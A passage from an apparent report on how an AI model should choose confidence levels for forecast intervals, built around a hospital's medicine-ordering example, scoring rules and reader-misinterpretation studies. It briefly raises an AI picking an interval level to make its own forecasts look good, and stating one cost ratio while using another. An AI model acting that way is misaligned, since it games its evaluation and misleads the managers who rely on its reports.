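Percentage error relative to the outcome, a penalty that businesses often use, has the worst effect. In three of the four surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents judged forecasts by it. In the simulation, it favoured the pessimist over the statistician by a factor of about 18. Low forecasts score better on this measure because an error counts for more when the outcome is small. For the hospital's usual medicine, the best-scoring forecast would be only about 40 doses below the mean, but for the medicine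 with outbreaks it would be more than 350 doses below.

Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the penalty in advance or asking for a particular feature of the distribution, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and using a penalty that rewards honest reports of it. He also proves that no such penalty exists for some features, including the average of the worst cases, a popular measure of risk in finance. For the hospital's usual medicine, average demand in the highest 10% of months is 1,351 doses. A manager might well want that number, but no penalty applied to it alone will reliably reward a forecaster for reporting it honestly.

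An assistant usually gets neither of Gneiting's instructions, but it can at least label its answer. "The median forecast is 1,000" is barely longer than "1,000", and from it the pharmacist learns that demand is as likely to be above 1,000 as below it. The pharmacist still doesn't learn how much higher demand could be, which is the main complaint against point estimates.

### "Incredible certitude"

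Manski calls the practice of publishing exact predictions that the evidence can't support "incredible certitude". His main example is the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how each major bill would affect the federal budget. In March 2010, it told Congress that two health care bills would together reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to new rules. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote in 1996 that revenue estimates for tax changes were often so uncertain that one could honestly report double or half the figure. If the health care estimate was that uncertain, the CBO could honestly have reported anything from $69 billion to $276 billion.

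In 2017, the CBO warned that its estimate for another health care bill was uncertain and said it had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes. But it gave only one number, a reduction of $337 billion. Manski suggests adding a low and a high estimate, such as the two ends of an 80% interval. The budget process needs one number for its accounts, so Manski would keep one, using an agreed convention to place it within the interval.

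Manski reports in *Remarks Related to "Fiscal Uncertainty and How to Deal with It"* (2014) that academics tended to like the idea, while people with experience in Washington tended to be sceptical. Some sceptics said that members of Congress couldn't cope with uncertainty. Others saw lawmaking as a strategic contest in which admitting uncertainty could lead to worse results. In a later paper, Manski looks for psychological evidence that people need certainty and finds little. He notes that clinical intolerance of uncertainty goes with an anxiety disorder that at most about 7% of people ever have. This is a weak test, because lawmakers without an anxiety disorder can still find ranges useless.

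A better defence of single numbers is that readers already know the numbers are uncertain and can allow for error themselves. There is good evidence for the first claim. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* reports a national survey of the US public in which most people who saw a single temperature forecast expected the actual temperature to fall within a range around it. In *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, Galvão and Mitchell (2022) ran online experiments with more than 7,000 British adults, some of whom saw only the official point estimate of recent economic growth. Most of the public understood that this figure could be wrong.

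But readers had little idea how wrong the point estimate could be. Past revisions to the growth figures had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval would be about 3 points wide. Among people who saw only the point estimate, the median range was 1 point wide in 2018 and 10 points wide in 2020. Some extra caution was reasonable in 2020, because the pandemic had just shrunk the economy by more than a fifth. In each year, about a third of all participants gave no range. Giving people numerical information about the uncertainty brought their expectations closer to the historical record and didn't reduce their trust in the statistics office.

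Readers can probably make a decent allowance for error when they get frequent feedback. People see every day how far the temperature was from the forecast, and a pharmacist with three years of an assistant's forecasts could make the same comparison for doses. Someone who asks an assistant about Montréal's population in 2027 has no such record. Even a good record doesn't fully replace a stated probability. Palmer and Richardson report that adding the usual spread of errors to the European Centre's single forecast made it more useful, but for forecasts several days ahead the ensemble was still better. Some days are harder to predict than others, and a reader who applies the same allowance every time can't tell which.

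## The case for letting the decision set the level

How much room to leave for error depends on both how likely an error is and how bad it would be. A hospital whose patients will die without a medicine should order more doses than one whose patients can safely wait a week, even if both have the same forecast. On this view, no confidence level is right for every decision, and anyone who picks one is assuming, knowingly or not, how bad errors would be.

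Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that we should demand more confidence that a drug is free of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug would do far more harm. Choosing a confidence level is therefore a value judgment. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook, according to which the customary levels arose "without any rigid theoretical justification".

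Landon and Singpurwalla (2007), in *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals*, apply the idea to forecasts. A university has to set aside money for students who return for a second year, and its forecast of their number is a normal distribution with a mean of 2,140 and a standard deviation of about 20. Landon and Singpurwalla give each interval a penalty equal to the square root of its width, plus an amount that grows with the square of any miss. The penalty for a miss below the interval is four times that for an equal miss above it. The expected total penalty is lowest for an interval 62 students wide, which has a level of about 88%. But the penalties are only illustrative, and the best level depends heavily on them. Doubling the penalty for width would lower it to about 76%.

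*Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (Almudevar, 2026) makes a similar argument about confidence intervals. Different statistical methods produce different intervals, but "a single optimal choice emerges" once people define precisely what the interval is for.

### How many doses to order

For the hospital, we can work out the best choice from just two costs. Suppose each dose it is short costs a, and each dose left over costs b. The pharmacist plans to order q doses and wonders whether to add one more. If demand exceeds q, the extra dose saves a. Otherwise it wastes b. Writing F(q) for the probability that demand is at most q, the extra dose is worth buying as long as

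a × (1 − F(q)) > b × F(q), which means F(q) < a/(a + b).

The pharmacist should keep adding doses until F(q) reaches a/(a + b), so the best order is the a/(a + b) quantile of demand. Economists call this the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who must choose how many copies to stock before knowing how many will sell.

*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) includes a short proof that covers demand curves of any shape. The expected cost is an amount that doesn't depend on the order, plus (a + b) times the sum of F(z) − a/(a + b) over every quantity z up to the order. Since F never falls, the terms in that sum are negative below the a/(a + b) quantile and positive above it. The cost therefore falls until the order reaches the quantile, and then rises.

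The newsvendor rule is the cost-loss rule applied to one dose at a time. In *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015) describe such choices as a "continuum of dichotomous decisions". They also note that choosing a quantile to act on implicitly sets a cost ratio.

Suppose the medicine costs $10 a dose and expires at the end of the month, and an emergency supplier charges $100 a dose when the hospital runs out. A leftover dose wastes $10 and a missing one costs an extra $90, so the ratio is 9 to 1. The best order is the 90% quantile, 1,256 doses, which is the top of the 80% interval. If the emergency price were $40, the ratio would be 3 to 1 and the best order would be 1,135, the top of the 50% interval. At $400, the ratio would be 39 to 1 and the best order 1,392, the top of the 95% interval.

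The last three columns of this table give the average monthly cost of ordering too many or too few doses:

| Emergency price | Cost ratio | Best quantile | Order 1,135 (top of 50%) | Order 1,256 (top of 80%) | Order 1,392 (top of 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 3 to 1 | 75% | **$2,540** | $2,940 | $4,000 |
| $100 | 9 to 1 | 90% | $4,330 | **$3,510** | $4,110 |
| $400 | 39 to 1 | 97.5% | $13,280 | $6,350 | **$4,680** |

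A manager who always orders the number at the top of a 95% interval is therefore acting as if a missing dose were 39 times as bad as a leftover one. That may be true of some medicines, but the usual arguments for 95% are not based on how bad a missing dose is compared with a leftover one.

A single number can rest on the same kind of unstated assumption. An assistant that answers "about 1,250 doses" may be forecasting average demand, or it may have added a safety margin to a forecast of 1,000.

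### How the interval score prices a miss

In 1972, the statistician Robert Winkler proposed a score for intervals that uses similar reasoning. It charges an interval for its width and for the distance of any miss. For an interval from l to u at level 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end, if the outcome is outside).

Lower scores are better. If demand is 1,300, the hospital's 80% interval of 744 to 1,256 scores 512 for its width plus 440 (10 × 44) for the miss, a total of 952.

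To see which interval has the best expected score, consider raising the upper end by one dose. The extra width always adds 1 to the score. If demand turns out to be above u, the miss also becomes one dose smaller, which takes off 2/α. Raising u is worthwhile as long as

(2/α) × (chance that demand exceeds u) > 1,

so the forecaster should stop when that chance has fallen to α/2. This happens at the 1 − α/2 quantile. Lowering the bottom end by one dose involves the same trade-off, so the best lower end is the α/2 quantile. Together these are the ends of the central interval, and a forecaster who reports that interval honestly gets the best expected score.

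The penalty for each dose by which demand misses the interval is 4 points at the 50% level, 10 at 80% and 40 at 95%. These penalties correspond to the ordering ratios of 3, 9 and 39 to 1. At the 80% level, for example, raising the top of the interval by one dose adds 1 point for width. If demand is above the interval, it also removes 10 points of penalty, for a net gain of 9. If demand is lower, it only adds the 1 point.

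If someone asks for an 80% interval, the honest answer of 744 to 1,256 gets a Winkler score of about 702 on average, where lower is better. Giving the 50% interval instead would score about 866, and the 95% interval about 822. Coverage alone can't provide this incentive to give the requested interval because, as Qin and Andriushchenko note, a model that always answered "between minus infinity and infinity" would have perfect coverage. They use Winkler's score to grade language models, but apply it to the logarithms of the numbers so that questions about very large quantities don't dominate the average.

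In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove that Winkler's score is essentially the only score for central intervals that treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when every figure shifts by the same amount. They also prove that, for the kinds of distributions that matter in practice, no score rewards honest reports of the shortest interval at a given level.

Treating both kinds of miss alike is reasonable when the forecaster knows nothing about the readers, but it doesn't suit the hospital. The top of the 80% interval is the best order when a missing dose is nine times as bad as a leftover one, and the bottom, 744, is best when the reverse is true. No hospital is in both situations at once, so a pharmacist placing an order needs only one of the two numbers.

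### What the assistant would do

An assistant that followed this approach would start by asking what the number is for. It should ask about things the pharmacist probably knows, such as the emergency supplier's price and whether leftover doses expire. The answers can change the best order. If leftover doses keep until next month and storing one costs only $1, the ratio rises from 9:1 to 90:1, and the best order rises from 1,256 to about 1,458.

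Sometimes the assistant can infer the costs from the conversation. If the pharmacist has already mentioned both prices, the assistant could reply: "Order about 1,256 doses. There is a 10% chance that you will need more. I have assumed that being a dose short costs nine times as much as having one left over." The pharmacist doesn't need to know what a quantile is to understand this, and can correct the assumption if it is wrong.

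The assistant should calculate the order rather than guess it. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), language models faced ordering problems in which average demand was 150. The best order ranged from 165 to 225 in the high-margin problems, but the models' orders stayed close to 150. In the low-margin problems, where the best order was below average demand, the models often moved in the wrong direction.

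An assistant also has to notice when it doesn't know enough to recommend an order. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) studies choices between acting and holding back, where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In some problems, the researchers withhold information about how bad each mistake would be. The model has to judge whether it can still make the decision and, if it can't, name what is missing.

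If nobody can supply the costs, the assistant can give several quantiles: "There is a 50% chance that 1,000 doses will be enough, a 75% chance that 1,135 will, a 90% chance that 1,256 will and a 97.5% chance that 1,392 will." Each reader can then choose the figure that suits their costs.

Several quantiles also help when costs alone don't determine the level. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) considers how to divide a fixed supply among several places. The expected shortage is smallest when every place has the same chance of receiving enough. In the paper's example, two places have average needs of 1 and 4 units, both forecast with exponential distributions. With 5 units to share, the best split is 1 and 4, which gives each place a 63% chance of having enough. With 10 units, the best split is 2 and 8, and the chance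 is 86%. So a forecaster who doesn't know the supply can't know which quantile to report.

Gerding and colleagues also tested whether a good general forecast leads to good allocations. They took ten models' forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in each US state on January 3, 2022, and used each model's forecasts to divide 15,000 hypothetical units of a medical resource among the states. One model ranked second on the weighted interval score, which Bracher and colleagues developed to combine interval scores at many levels. The same model ranked third from last when judged by the shortages that a perfect allocation would have avoided. Over thirteen weeks, however, the two rankings were broadly similar. A good general score is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a forecast will suit a particular decision.

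### Can users state their costs?

Many users can't put a number on the loss from a missing dose, especially when the loss is a patient's suffering. Landon and Singpurwalla acknowledge that such values are sometimes hard to determine, and suggest that this may be why people rely on convention.

But a rough answer is usually good enough. Suppose the true ratio is 9 to 1. A pharmacist who guesses 18 to 1 will order 1,324 doses and pay about 5% more than necessary on average. One who guesses 4.5 to 1 will order 1,182 and pay about 8% more. A guess that is ten times too high, however, raises the average cost by about a third, and one that is ten times too low more than doubles it.

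The assistant could also ask how often the hospital would accept running short. If the manager says once in twenty months, the matching order is the 95% quantile, 1,329 doses, which implies that a missing dose costs 19 times as much as an unused one. The assistant can then ask whether that ratio sounds right. People who struggle to price a missing dose may still be able to say that 19 to 1 is far too low.

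A more basic limitation of the ordering rule is that it assumes every missing dose does the same harm. If a neighbouring hospital can lend the first 50 doses, or if a shortage of 100 would close a ward, the assistant needs to know how the harm changes with the size of the shortage, and it needs the whole demand curve.

### When several people use one answer

A forecast that suits the pharmacist may not suit other users. Jeffrey (1956) raised this problem in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a reply to Rudner. Suppose a scientist has to decide whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe. The same evidence could be strong enough for a vet who wants to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor who wants to give it to children.

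Jeffrey argues that using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't solve the problem, because it is wrong for people with less at stake. The same objection applies to using 95% intervals just to be safe. In the table above, a hospital that can buy emergency doses for $40 pays 57% more than necessary if it orders the top of the 95% interval.

Jeffrey's solution is either to give both people the probability and let each decide, or to make a separate decision for each. Assistants can give several quantiles to a group or, unlike the writer of a published forecast, answer each person separately.

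Even so, people may pass a number on without its label. If the pharmacist forwards only "1,256" and not "90% chance of being enough", a finance officer may mistake it for expected demand.

### Who decides what a shortage is worth?

An assistant that infers how bad each error would be is making part of the decision. *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas, who thinks scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". Many people who would accept this from a scientist would be less happy to let an AI system decide how much a missed treatment matters. The hospital's managers are responsible for that judgment, and they may not notice that the assistant has made it for them.

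The best reply is that a fixed level also assumes a cost ratio. If the hospital orders the top of whatever interval it receives, an assistant that always gives 95% intervals has in effect chosen 39 to 1 for every medicine. If the assistant states the ratio it assumed, the managers can at least correct it. This reply fails if the assistant doesn't state its ratio, or states one and uses another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a way to check for such a mismatch, which is to estimate the costs that best explain a model's decisions and compare them with the costs the model reports.

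An assistant could also count the harm of a shortage twice, when it should affect only the size of the order and not the forecast of demand. Suppose the assistant raises its forecast of average demand from 1,000 to 1,100 because shortages are serious. If it then takes the 90% quantile as well, it will recommend 1,356 doses. The hospital will think it has a 10% chance of running short, when the chance is really about 4%. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tests for this kind of shift by asking for the model's probability before mentioning any actions or payoffs, and again when it makes the decision.

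### A default that can change

The remaining objection is that people learn how far to trust a forecast more easily when its level stays the same. This is less of a problem for the ordering rule because its level depends only on the cost ratio. The pharmacist would get the 90% quantile of demand for this medicine every month until prices changed, even if demand became harder to predict.

In Landon and Singpurwalla's method, the level can also depend on the forecast. If the standard deviation of the university's forecast doubled, the best level would rise from 88% to about 96%, even if the charges stayed the same. They accept such changes as "the price that one must pay to ensure coherence". For an assistant, this drawback seems too serious, because readers could no longer compare the widths of its intervals.

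A pharmacist who orders twenty medicines with different cost ratios would still have to get used to several levels. The assistant's record would also be harder to check, unless the assistant stored the same set of quantiles for every forecast. And a model that picks its own level might pick one that makes its forecasts look good.

A sensible compromise is to use one level by default and change it only when the user has stated or confirmed the costs. The assistant would give the level every time and explain any change. For example, the pharmacist would get an 80% interval when asking about a new medicine, and a recommended order once the prices were known.

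The table of ordering costs gives some guidance on which default to use, at least for readers who order the top of the range. Across its three rows, ordering the top of the 80% interval costs at most 36% more than the best order, compared with 57% for the 95% interval and 184% for the 50% interval. In dollars, 95% does slightly better than 80%, with a worst excess of about $1,450 a month against $1,670. Either would be a much safer default than 50%, whose worst excess is about $8,600 a month.

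## What readers take each format to mean

That comparison assumes that the hospital understands the range it gets, but experiments suggest that many readers wouldn't. As the confidence level rises, some misreadings become more common and others do less harm, so misreadings matter when choosing a level.

### Treating the ends as pass marks

If an assistant gives the hospital a 50% interval of 865 to 1,135 doses and demand turns out to be 1,200, the forecast may still have been good. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) tested whether people see it that way. In one experiment, 248 Americans read two geologists' forecasts of how far a flood would spread. Geologist A gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km, and geologist B gave a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. Almost the same bell curve fits both forecasts, so the geologists didn't disagree.

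The participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). B's forecast averaged 6.06 and A's averaged 3.17, even though A had given a 50% chance that the water would stop outside the range.

In another experiment, 170 Norwegian students each saw either a wide or a narrow range for a flood that reached 8 km. They rated "2 to 8 km" as more correct than "5 to 7 km", although the narrow forecast included a closer single guess (6 km, against 5 km). Half the students also saw a confidence level (90% for the wide range, 70% for the narrow one), which made no detectable difference. The gap in ratings between the two ranges was even larger among students who were good with numbers.

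Where an outcome falls within a forecast range hardly affects how readers judge the forecast. When a hydrologist forecast that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 cm, students gave similar ratings whether it rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, but much lower ratings if it rose by 70 cm. When the forecast was "40 cm", ratings fell steadily as the actual rise moved away from 40 cm. Ratings of expertise and trust followed the same pattern.

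A hospital that judges forecasts like this will count every miss as a failure. Misses are rarer at higher confidence levels, so the boundary effect does less damage there. People arguably should judge each miss more harshly at 95% than at 50%, but we can't learn from the flood experiment whether they do, because B's 90% range always contained the outcome.

Yaniv and Foster's participants seem to have done the opposite when they preferred a narrow estimate that just missed the truth. Teigen and colleagues point out that these participants were stating a preference, not judging accuracy, and that the wide estimates they rejected were quite misleading. People can also call a forecast wrong afterwards without having thought beforehand that the outcome was impossible. The experiments show how people assign blame, which matters if the hospital is deciding whether to keep using the assistant.

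### Reading width as ignorance

Readers go wrong when they take a wide range as a sign of ignorance without checking that it has the same confidence level as the ranges they are comparing it with. They also go wrong when they think a wide range is less likely to contain the truth.

In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues report five experiments with 923 students and online workers. Participants compared forecasts from different teams of climate scientists, such as warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and warming of 2.2 to 5.4°C. Most thought the wide range conveyed more uncertainty, which is reasonable. But when asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one. About a quarter chose the narrow one, which can't be more likely to be correct because the wide range includes every value in it.

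In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained to 105 students in Oslo that a wide range can be linked with uncertainty or with a better chance of being correct. The students found the link with uncertainty more natural, but only by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, so the other link isn't very strange to people once someone explains it.

None of these climate forecasts came with a confidence level, and stating one seems to make a big difference. When Teigen and colleagues gave no levels in an experiment, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain. In the flood experiment, where the ranges came with levels of 50% and 90%, 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. The comparison is rough because the first experiment was about lava and had different participants, but it suggests readers notice the percentage when they judge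 how sure a forecaster is, even if they ignore it when they judge who was right.

An assistant that leaves out the confidence level has a reason to keep its ranges narrow, because a manager who sees only "608 to 1,392" may conclude that the assistant knows very little. This concern is a much weaker argument against 95% when the level is included. Løhre and colleagues didn't vary the level, so it isn't clear how fast the impression of ignorance grows as the level rises.

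Rude (2023) predicts that people will find narrow forecasts more credible than wide ones when they think the answer is knowable. If so, a wide range for last month's demand, which somebody could look up, would hurt an assistant's credibility more than the same range for next month's demand.

### Guessing what lies between the ends

Readers who understand both ends of a range still have to guess how likely the values in between are. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that these guesses vary a lot in *At Home on the Range*. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) summarize the results in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Among people who saw only a range, about as many thought that every value was equally likely as thought that values near the middle were more likely. Between 8% and 12% thought that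 the ends were the most likely values. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made people less likely to make the mistake of treating all values as equally likely or the ends as most likely.

*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) provides the clearest evidence on whether the confidence level matters. Rinne and Mazzocco gave 200 psychology students intervals for the annual rainfall in four fictitious towns, at levels of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. All four intervals came from bell curves with the same standard deviation, about 6 inches. For each town, the students quickly estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%.

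Rinne and Mazzocco then worked out which shape best fitted each student's three answers. After they excluded six students, the shares were:

| Level of the interval | Flat (all values equally likely) | Bell curve | Sharper peak than a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| 75% | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 90% | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| 95% | 48% | 20% | 32% |

The flat reading was about three times as common with 95% intervals as with 60% intervals. Even students whose answers fit a bell curve overestimated its spread by nearly 30% on average with the 95% interval, but they were almost exactly right with the 60% interval.

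Students with high maths scores were more accurate overall, but they were also more likely to assume a flat distribution. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that these students reasoned proportionally, assuming that half an interval's width contained half its probability. This is a poor approximation for a wide interval, because the outer parts of a bell curve contain little probability.

Suppose a hospital manager spreads the stated probability evenly across the interval. With the 95% interval, the manager will think demand has a 48% chance of being within 200 doses of the mean, when the chance is really 68%, and a 26% chance of exceeding 1,200, when the chance is really 16%. The same mistake with the 80% interval gives 62% and 19%, which are much closer to the true figures. With the 50% interval, 1,200 is outside the range, so the manager has to guess how the remaining probability is spread.

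Rinne and Mazzocco recommend 75% as a conventional level. Their results support 75% over 90% or 95%, but 60% did about as well. They didn't test 50% or 80%, and the share of flat readings jumps from 25% to 44% between the tested levels on either side of 80%. They also acknowledge that fitting a shape to three quick guesses is imprecise.

There is some evidence that people do better with familiar quantities. In *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, participants estimated the chance that the temperature would exceed various values, and their answers implied a distribution close to a bell curve. Most people have seen many more temperature forecasts than forecasts of demand for a medicine.

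Readers also tend to assume that the most likely value is in the middle of the range. Smithson (2015) reanalysed 8,665 sets of answers in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, in which people gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of a probability. In 75% of cases, the best estimate was within 5 percentage points of the midpoint. These were people's own ranges, so this is only indirect evidence about how they read someone else's.

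Assuming that the middle of a range is most likely does no harm for the hospital's usual medicine, but it causes errors for the medicine affected by occasional outbreaks, whose median demand is also 1,000. Its 50% interval is 714 to 1,401, with a midpoint of 1,057. Its 80% interval is 527 to 1,898, with a midpoint of 1,212, and its 95% interval is 375 to 2,664, with a midpoint of 1,520. A pharmacist who uses the midpoint as a forecast will overestimate typical demand by about 50% with the 95% interval, but by only 6% with the 50% interval.

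People may also read a range in the way that suits them. In *Seeing what you want to see*, Dieckmann's team found that readers' motivations and worldviews affected which values they thought were likely, even after accounting for skill with numbers. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A finance officer who wants a small order could easily decide that the bottom half of "744 to 1,256" is more likely, while the pharmacist could decide the same about the top half.

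### Seeing a high and a low

Some readers don't notice that a range is about uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe an experiment with weather forecasts that gave an 80% interval for the temperature. A bracket marked the interval around the best forecast, and a prominent key explained it. Even so, 36% of participants read the bracket as a definite forecast of the day's temperature range, with the daytime high at the top and the nighttime low at the bottom.

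Joslyn and Savelli tried to fix this with broken lines, blurred ends and a key inside the graphic, but people kept making the mistake at about the same rate. Some even made it when the forecast gave a single temperature with a "plus or minus" figure and they had to calculate the high and low themselves. The mistake almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the graphic with text giving the same information, and 94% of people identified the right temperatures.

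Weather websites usually show a high and a low, so people probably expected to see them. A pharmacist might similarly read a bracket from 744 to 1,256 as demand in the quietest and busiest months of the year. Experts make such mistakes too. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which a third of professional forecasters thought deeper colours on a map meant more rain, when the colours showed a higher chance of rain.

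The experiments used only 80% intervals. There is no obvious reason why the mistake would be more common at another level, since people who make it aren't thinking about probability. But it would lead to larger errors at higher levels. A pharmacist who takes the top of the range as the forecast will be 135 doses too high with the 50% interval, 256 with the 80% interval and 392 with the 95% interval.

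This also weakens the argument for putting two intervals on a chart, since readers could easily mistake the bands for something other than uncertainty. The problem is much smaller for an assistant that answers in sentences.

### Mistaking an average for an outcome

Hofman and colleagues found that people who saw confidence intervals, which describe only the average, thought a treatment was more effective and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals. They also underestimated how much individual results vary. Rescaling the chart's axis helped, but less than showing prediction intervals or an animation of possible outcomes.

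The comparison of the two kinds of interval used only the 95% level, but choosing another level wouldn't solve the problem. With three years of records, the hospital's interval for next month's demand is about six times as wide as its interval for average demand at any confidence level. Next month's demand has a 25% chance of falling inside the 95% interval for the average, a 17% chance of falling inside the 80% interval, and a 9% chance of falling inside the 50% interval.

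### Misreading words, chances and single numbers

Readers misunderstand a confidence level more when a word replaces the percentage. Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries eight sentences from an IPCC report containing terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely". People took these terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the IPCC's numerical range in the same sentence reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

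Official definitions of "likely" differ too. The term means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for EFSA and 60% to 90% for NATO (Teigen, 2022, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*). If an assistant follows EFSA's scale and tells the hospital that demand is "likely" to be between 744 and 1,256 doses, the chance that demand will exceed 1,200 could be from 10% to 23%.

According to Teigen, the only unambiguous probability terms are those for the middle and the two ends of the scale, such as "about as likely as not" and "impossible". This gives 50% intervals an advantage, since an assistant can state their confidence level in ordinary words: "Demand is about as likely as not to be between 865 and 1,135." This wording might also stop people from mistaking a 50% interval for a 95% one, though that would need testing.

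People also misread numerical probabilities. Joslyn and Savelli report that when Germans saw a forecast with a 30% chance of rain, most thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Either way, they thought it would definitely rain. This mistake is small when the chance is 95% but large when it is 30%. A manager who hears about a "16% chance of demand above 1,200" could similarly think that demand will definitely exceed 1,200, perhaps by 16%.

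Previous forecasts also affect how people interpret a probability. Hart and colleagues describe research in which an event with a 30% chance seemed less remote if the earlier forecast had been 20% than if it had been 40%. People seem to expect the trend to continue. An assistant that updates its forecast every week could therefore leave two hospitals with different impressions of the same probability.

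Readers given a single number add their own margin of error. In the temperature experiments, Joslyn and Savelli asked people for the highest and lowest values that wouldn't surprise them. Those who had seen only a point forecast gave wider ranges than those who had seen an 80% interval. In their earlier paper, *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, people with intervals were also better at spotting unreliable forecasts. Galvão and Mitchell's participants made the opposite error in 2018, allowing for far too little uncertainty around a growth figure. So a forecaster who gives a single number can't assume that readers will err in a particular direction.

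### Wordings that help

In EFSA's guidance, Hart and colleagues advise communicators never to give a range without the probability that it contains the true value, because its meaning is otherwise ambiguous. GPT-5.1's "plausible range" for Montréal lacks this probability. Hart and colleagues also suggest adding a central estimate so that readers don't focus too much on the ends of the range, but they prefer not to call it the "best" estimate because readers could then focus too much on it.

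EFSA advises communicators who use both a number and a word to put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because English speakers interpret that order more consistently. It also advises against words such as "about" and "up to", which people understand differently.

EFSA prefers "90% certain" to "90% probability" because the word "certain" makes clear that the figure is a judgment and not a frequency. Teigen describes experiments in which people gave higher percentages for "I am certain" than for "it is certain" when talking about the same event, so an assistant should probably pick one form and use it consistently.

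Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited and that some of their advice rests on their own judgment. Many of the studies they reviewed presented ranges, but only a few gave a confidence level. Their advice to state the level is sensible, but it doesn't help much in choosing one.

Changing the verb can weaken the boundary effect. In the last experiment by Teigen and colleagues, students read that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 cm and completed the sentence "The water level can rise by … cm". Most wrote 60. When they learned that the lake had risen by 70 cm, they still thought the statement was fairly accurate. Readers would probably be as lenient with "Demand can reach 1,256", but the pharmacist couldn't tell from it how likely that is.

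A better option may be to give the chance of a miss on each side: "There is an 80% chance that demand will be between 744 and 1,256 doses, a 10% chance that it will be lower and a 10% chance that it will be higher." The hospital would know in advance that misses are normal, and would be less likely to mistake the two numbers for a quiet month and a busy one. The closest evidence is Joslyn and Savelli's report that fewer people misread a 70% chance of rain when the forecast also gave the 30% chance of no rain. None of the experiments described here tested this kind of wording for a range.

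Practice may help more than explanation. In the temperature experiments, people were less likely to mistake the bracket for a high and a low after their first attempt at using it, but having an experimenter read the key aloud beforehand didn't help. Someone who asks an assistant only one question doesn't get that practice. Unlike the participants, who couldn't question the forecaster, people using an assistant can ask what "80%" means, but a reader who is sure that 744 and 1,256 are the quietest and busiest months has no reason to ask.

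## Whether the format changes decisions

A misreading matters to the hospital only if it changes what the pharmacist orders. Someone who misunderstands a range may still order a sensible number of doses, and understanding it doesn't guarantee a good order. In many studies of forecast formats, researchers ask people which format they prefer or how much they trust the forecast. Those answers don't measure how well people then choose, and in several experiments the formats ranked differently on preference, trust and quality of choices.

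### The format people like best

Önkal and Bolger compared 95% intervals, 50% intervals, directional probabilities and point forecasts. Their participants were 102 business students in Turkey who were taking a forecasting course. Each student forecast 16 series of what they thought were real share prices, using all four formats, and rated how useful each format was to a forecaster. The students then received forecasts for 16 other shares, again in all four formats, chose four shares to invest in, and rated the formats as users. In each role, they gave ratings before and after seeing their results, from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful):

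| Format | As forecaster, before results | As forecaster, after results | As user, before results | As user, after results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 5.55 | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.33 |
| Directional probability | 4.98 | 4.69 | 5.21 | 5.06 |
| 50% interval | 4.78 | 4.71 | 4.93 | 4.82 |
| Point forecast | 4.68 | 4.45 | 4.74 | 4.68 |

The students ranked the 95% interval first every time and the point forecast last. But their own 95% intervals contained the actual price only 73% of the time, while their 50% intervals contained it 51% of the time. They still preferred the 95% interval after seeing these figures, even though they were worse at producing it. Their directional forecasts were also overconfident. They gave an average probability of 70%, but only 61% of the directions were correct.

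Önkal and Bolger suggest that a 50% interval may seem uninformative because the price is as likely to fall outside it as inside. They cite earlier research in which people who received 50% probabilities took them as a sign that the forecaster was incompetent, ignorant or lazy. They also wonder whether students would have preferred a 75% interval to both the 50% and 95% intervals. Such a preference would help the case for 80%, but they tested nothing between 50% and 95%.

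The students' ratings also seem to have had little to do with the quality of the intervals. Önkal and Bolger gave one group intervals calculated from a standard formula, another group intervals half as wide, and a third group intervals 50% wider, all with the same labels. If the regular intervals were correct, the narrow "95%" intervals should have contained only about 67% of prices. Yet before seeing their results, the three groups rated the 95% interval almost equally, at 5.59 for the regular version, 5.50 for the narrow and 5.47 for the wide. Some students explained afterwards that they had used the other formats to make up for intervals that seemed too narrow or too wide.

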